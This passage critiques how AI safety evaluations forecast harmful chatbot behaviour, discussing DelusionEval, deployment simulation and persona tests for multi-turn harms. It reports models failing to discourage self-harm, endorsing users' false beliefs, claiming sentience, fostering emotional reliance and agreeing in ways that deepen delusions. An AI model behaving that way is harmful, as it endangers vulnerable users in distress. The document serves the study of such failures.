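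An evaluation that regenerates one reply at a time can still cover long conversations, since the reply can come at the end of one. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions. At each user message, the model under test wrote a new reply to the original conversation, without seeing its own earlier replies.

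When the team included 350 more messages from the original conversation, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The model was answering the same user messages with more or less history before them, so the history itself must have made some difference. The escalation in Claude's logs is weaker evidence of this, because people with stronger delusions may simply have talked for longer.

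The method can't show whether the new model would have led the user into the same situation. Let *h* be everything said before a reply. After release, the failure rate is

Σ P(*h* with the new model) × P(new model fails | *h*)

but deployment simulation measures

Σ P(*h* with the old model) × P(new model fails | *h*)

Suppose 1% of the old model's replies come in conversations where the user is becoming delusional, and the new model's tendency to agree would raise that share to 3%. The new model gives a bad reply 20% of the time in those conversations and never does elsewhere. The simulation forecasts a failure rate of 0.2%, but the real rate is 0.6%. If the new model were instead better than the old one at preventing delusions, the forecast would be too high.

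*DelusionEval* has this problem in an extreme form. GPT-4o had written most of the earlier replies in the excerpts, which the team chose because they contained harmful behaviour. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of its replies. That figure measures how it continues a conversation that already contains harmful behaviour. As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, a newer model might never reach that point by itself. They did not compare the results with live conversations, with either real people or simulated users.

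OpenAI's finding is also weaker than it sounds. Williams and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and give no figures for them. The models they studied were closely related, so users may have ended up in much the same situations with the new one as with the old one. Many of the failures they tracked, such as invented facts, can occur in a first reply, without building up over several turns. Simulating several turns also requires a simulated user, whose unrealistic behaviour could cancel out any gain.

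The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 underestimated emotional reliance by a factor of three and reinforcement of delusions or mania by a factor of about 1.7. Emotional reliance seems especially likely to build up over time, and both errors are in the direction one would expect if the method missed gradual harm. But the forecasts also underestimated hate by a factor of about 1.6 and harassment by about 1.7, so the cause could be something that affects many kinds of failure.

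A persona test lets the new model shape the whole conversation, but it is less realistic because a simulated user writes every user message. OpenAI could check whether the extra turns are worth the loss of realism by publishing separate one-turn and multi-turn forecasts for emotional reliance and delusions, then comparing both with what happens after the next release.
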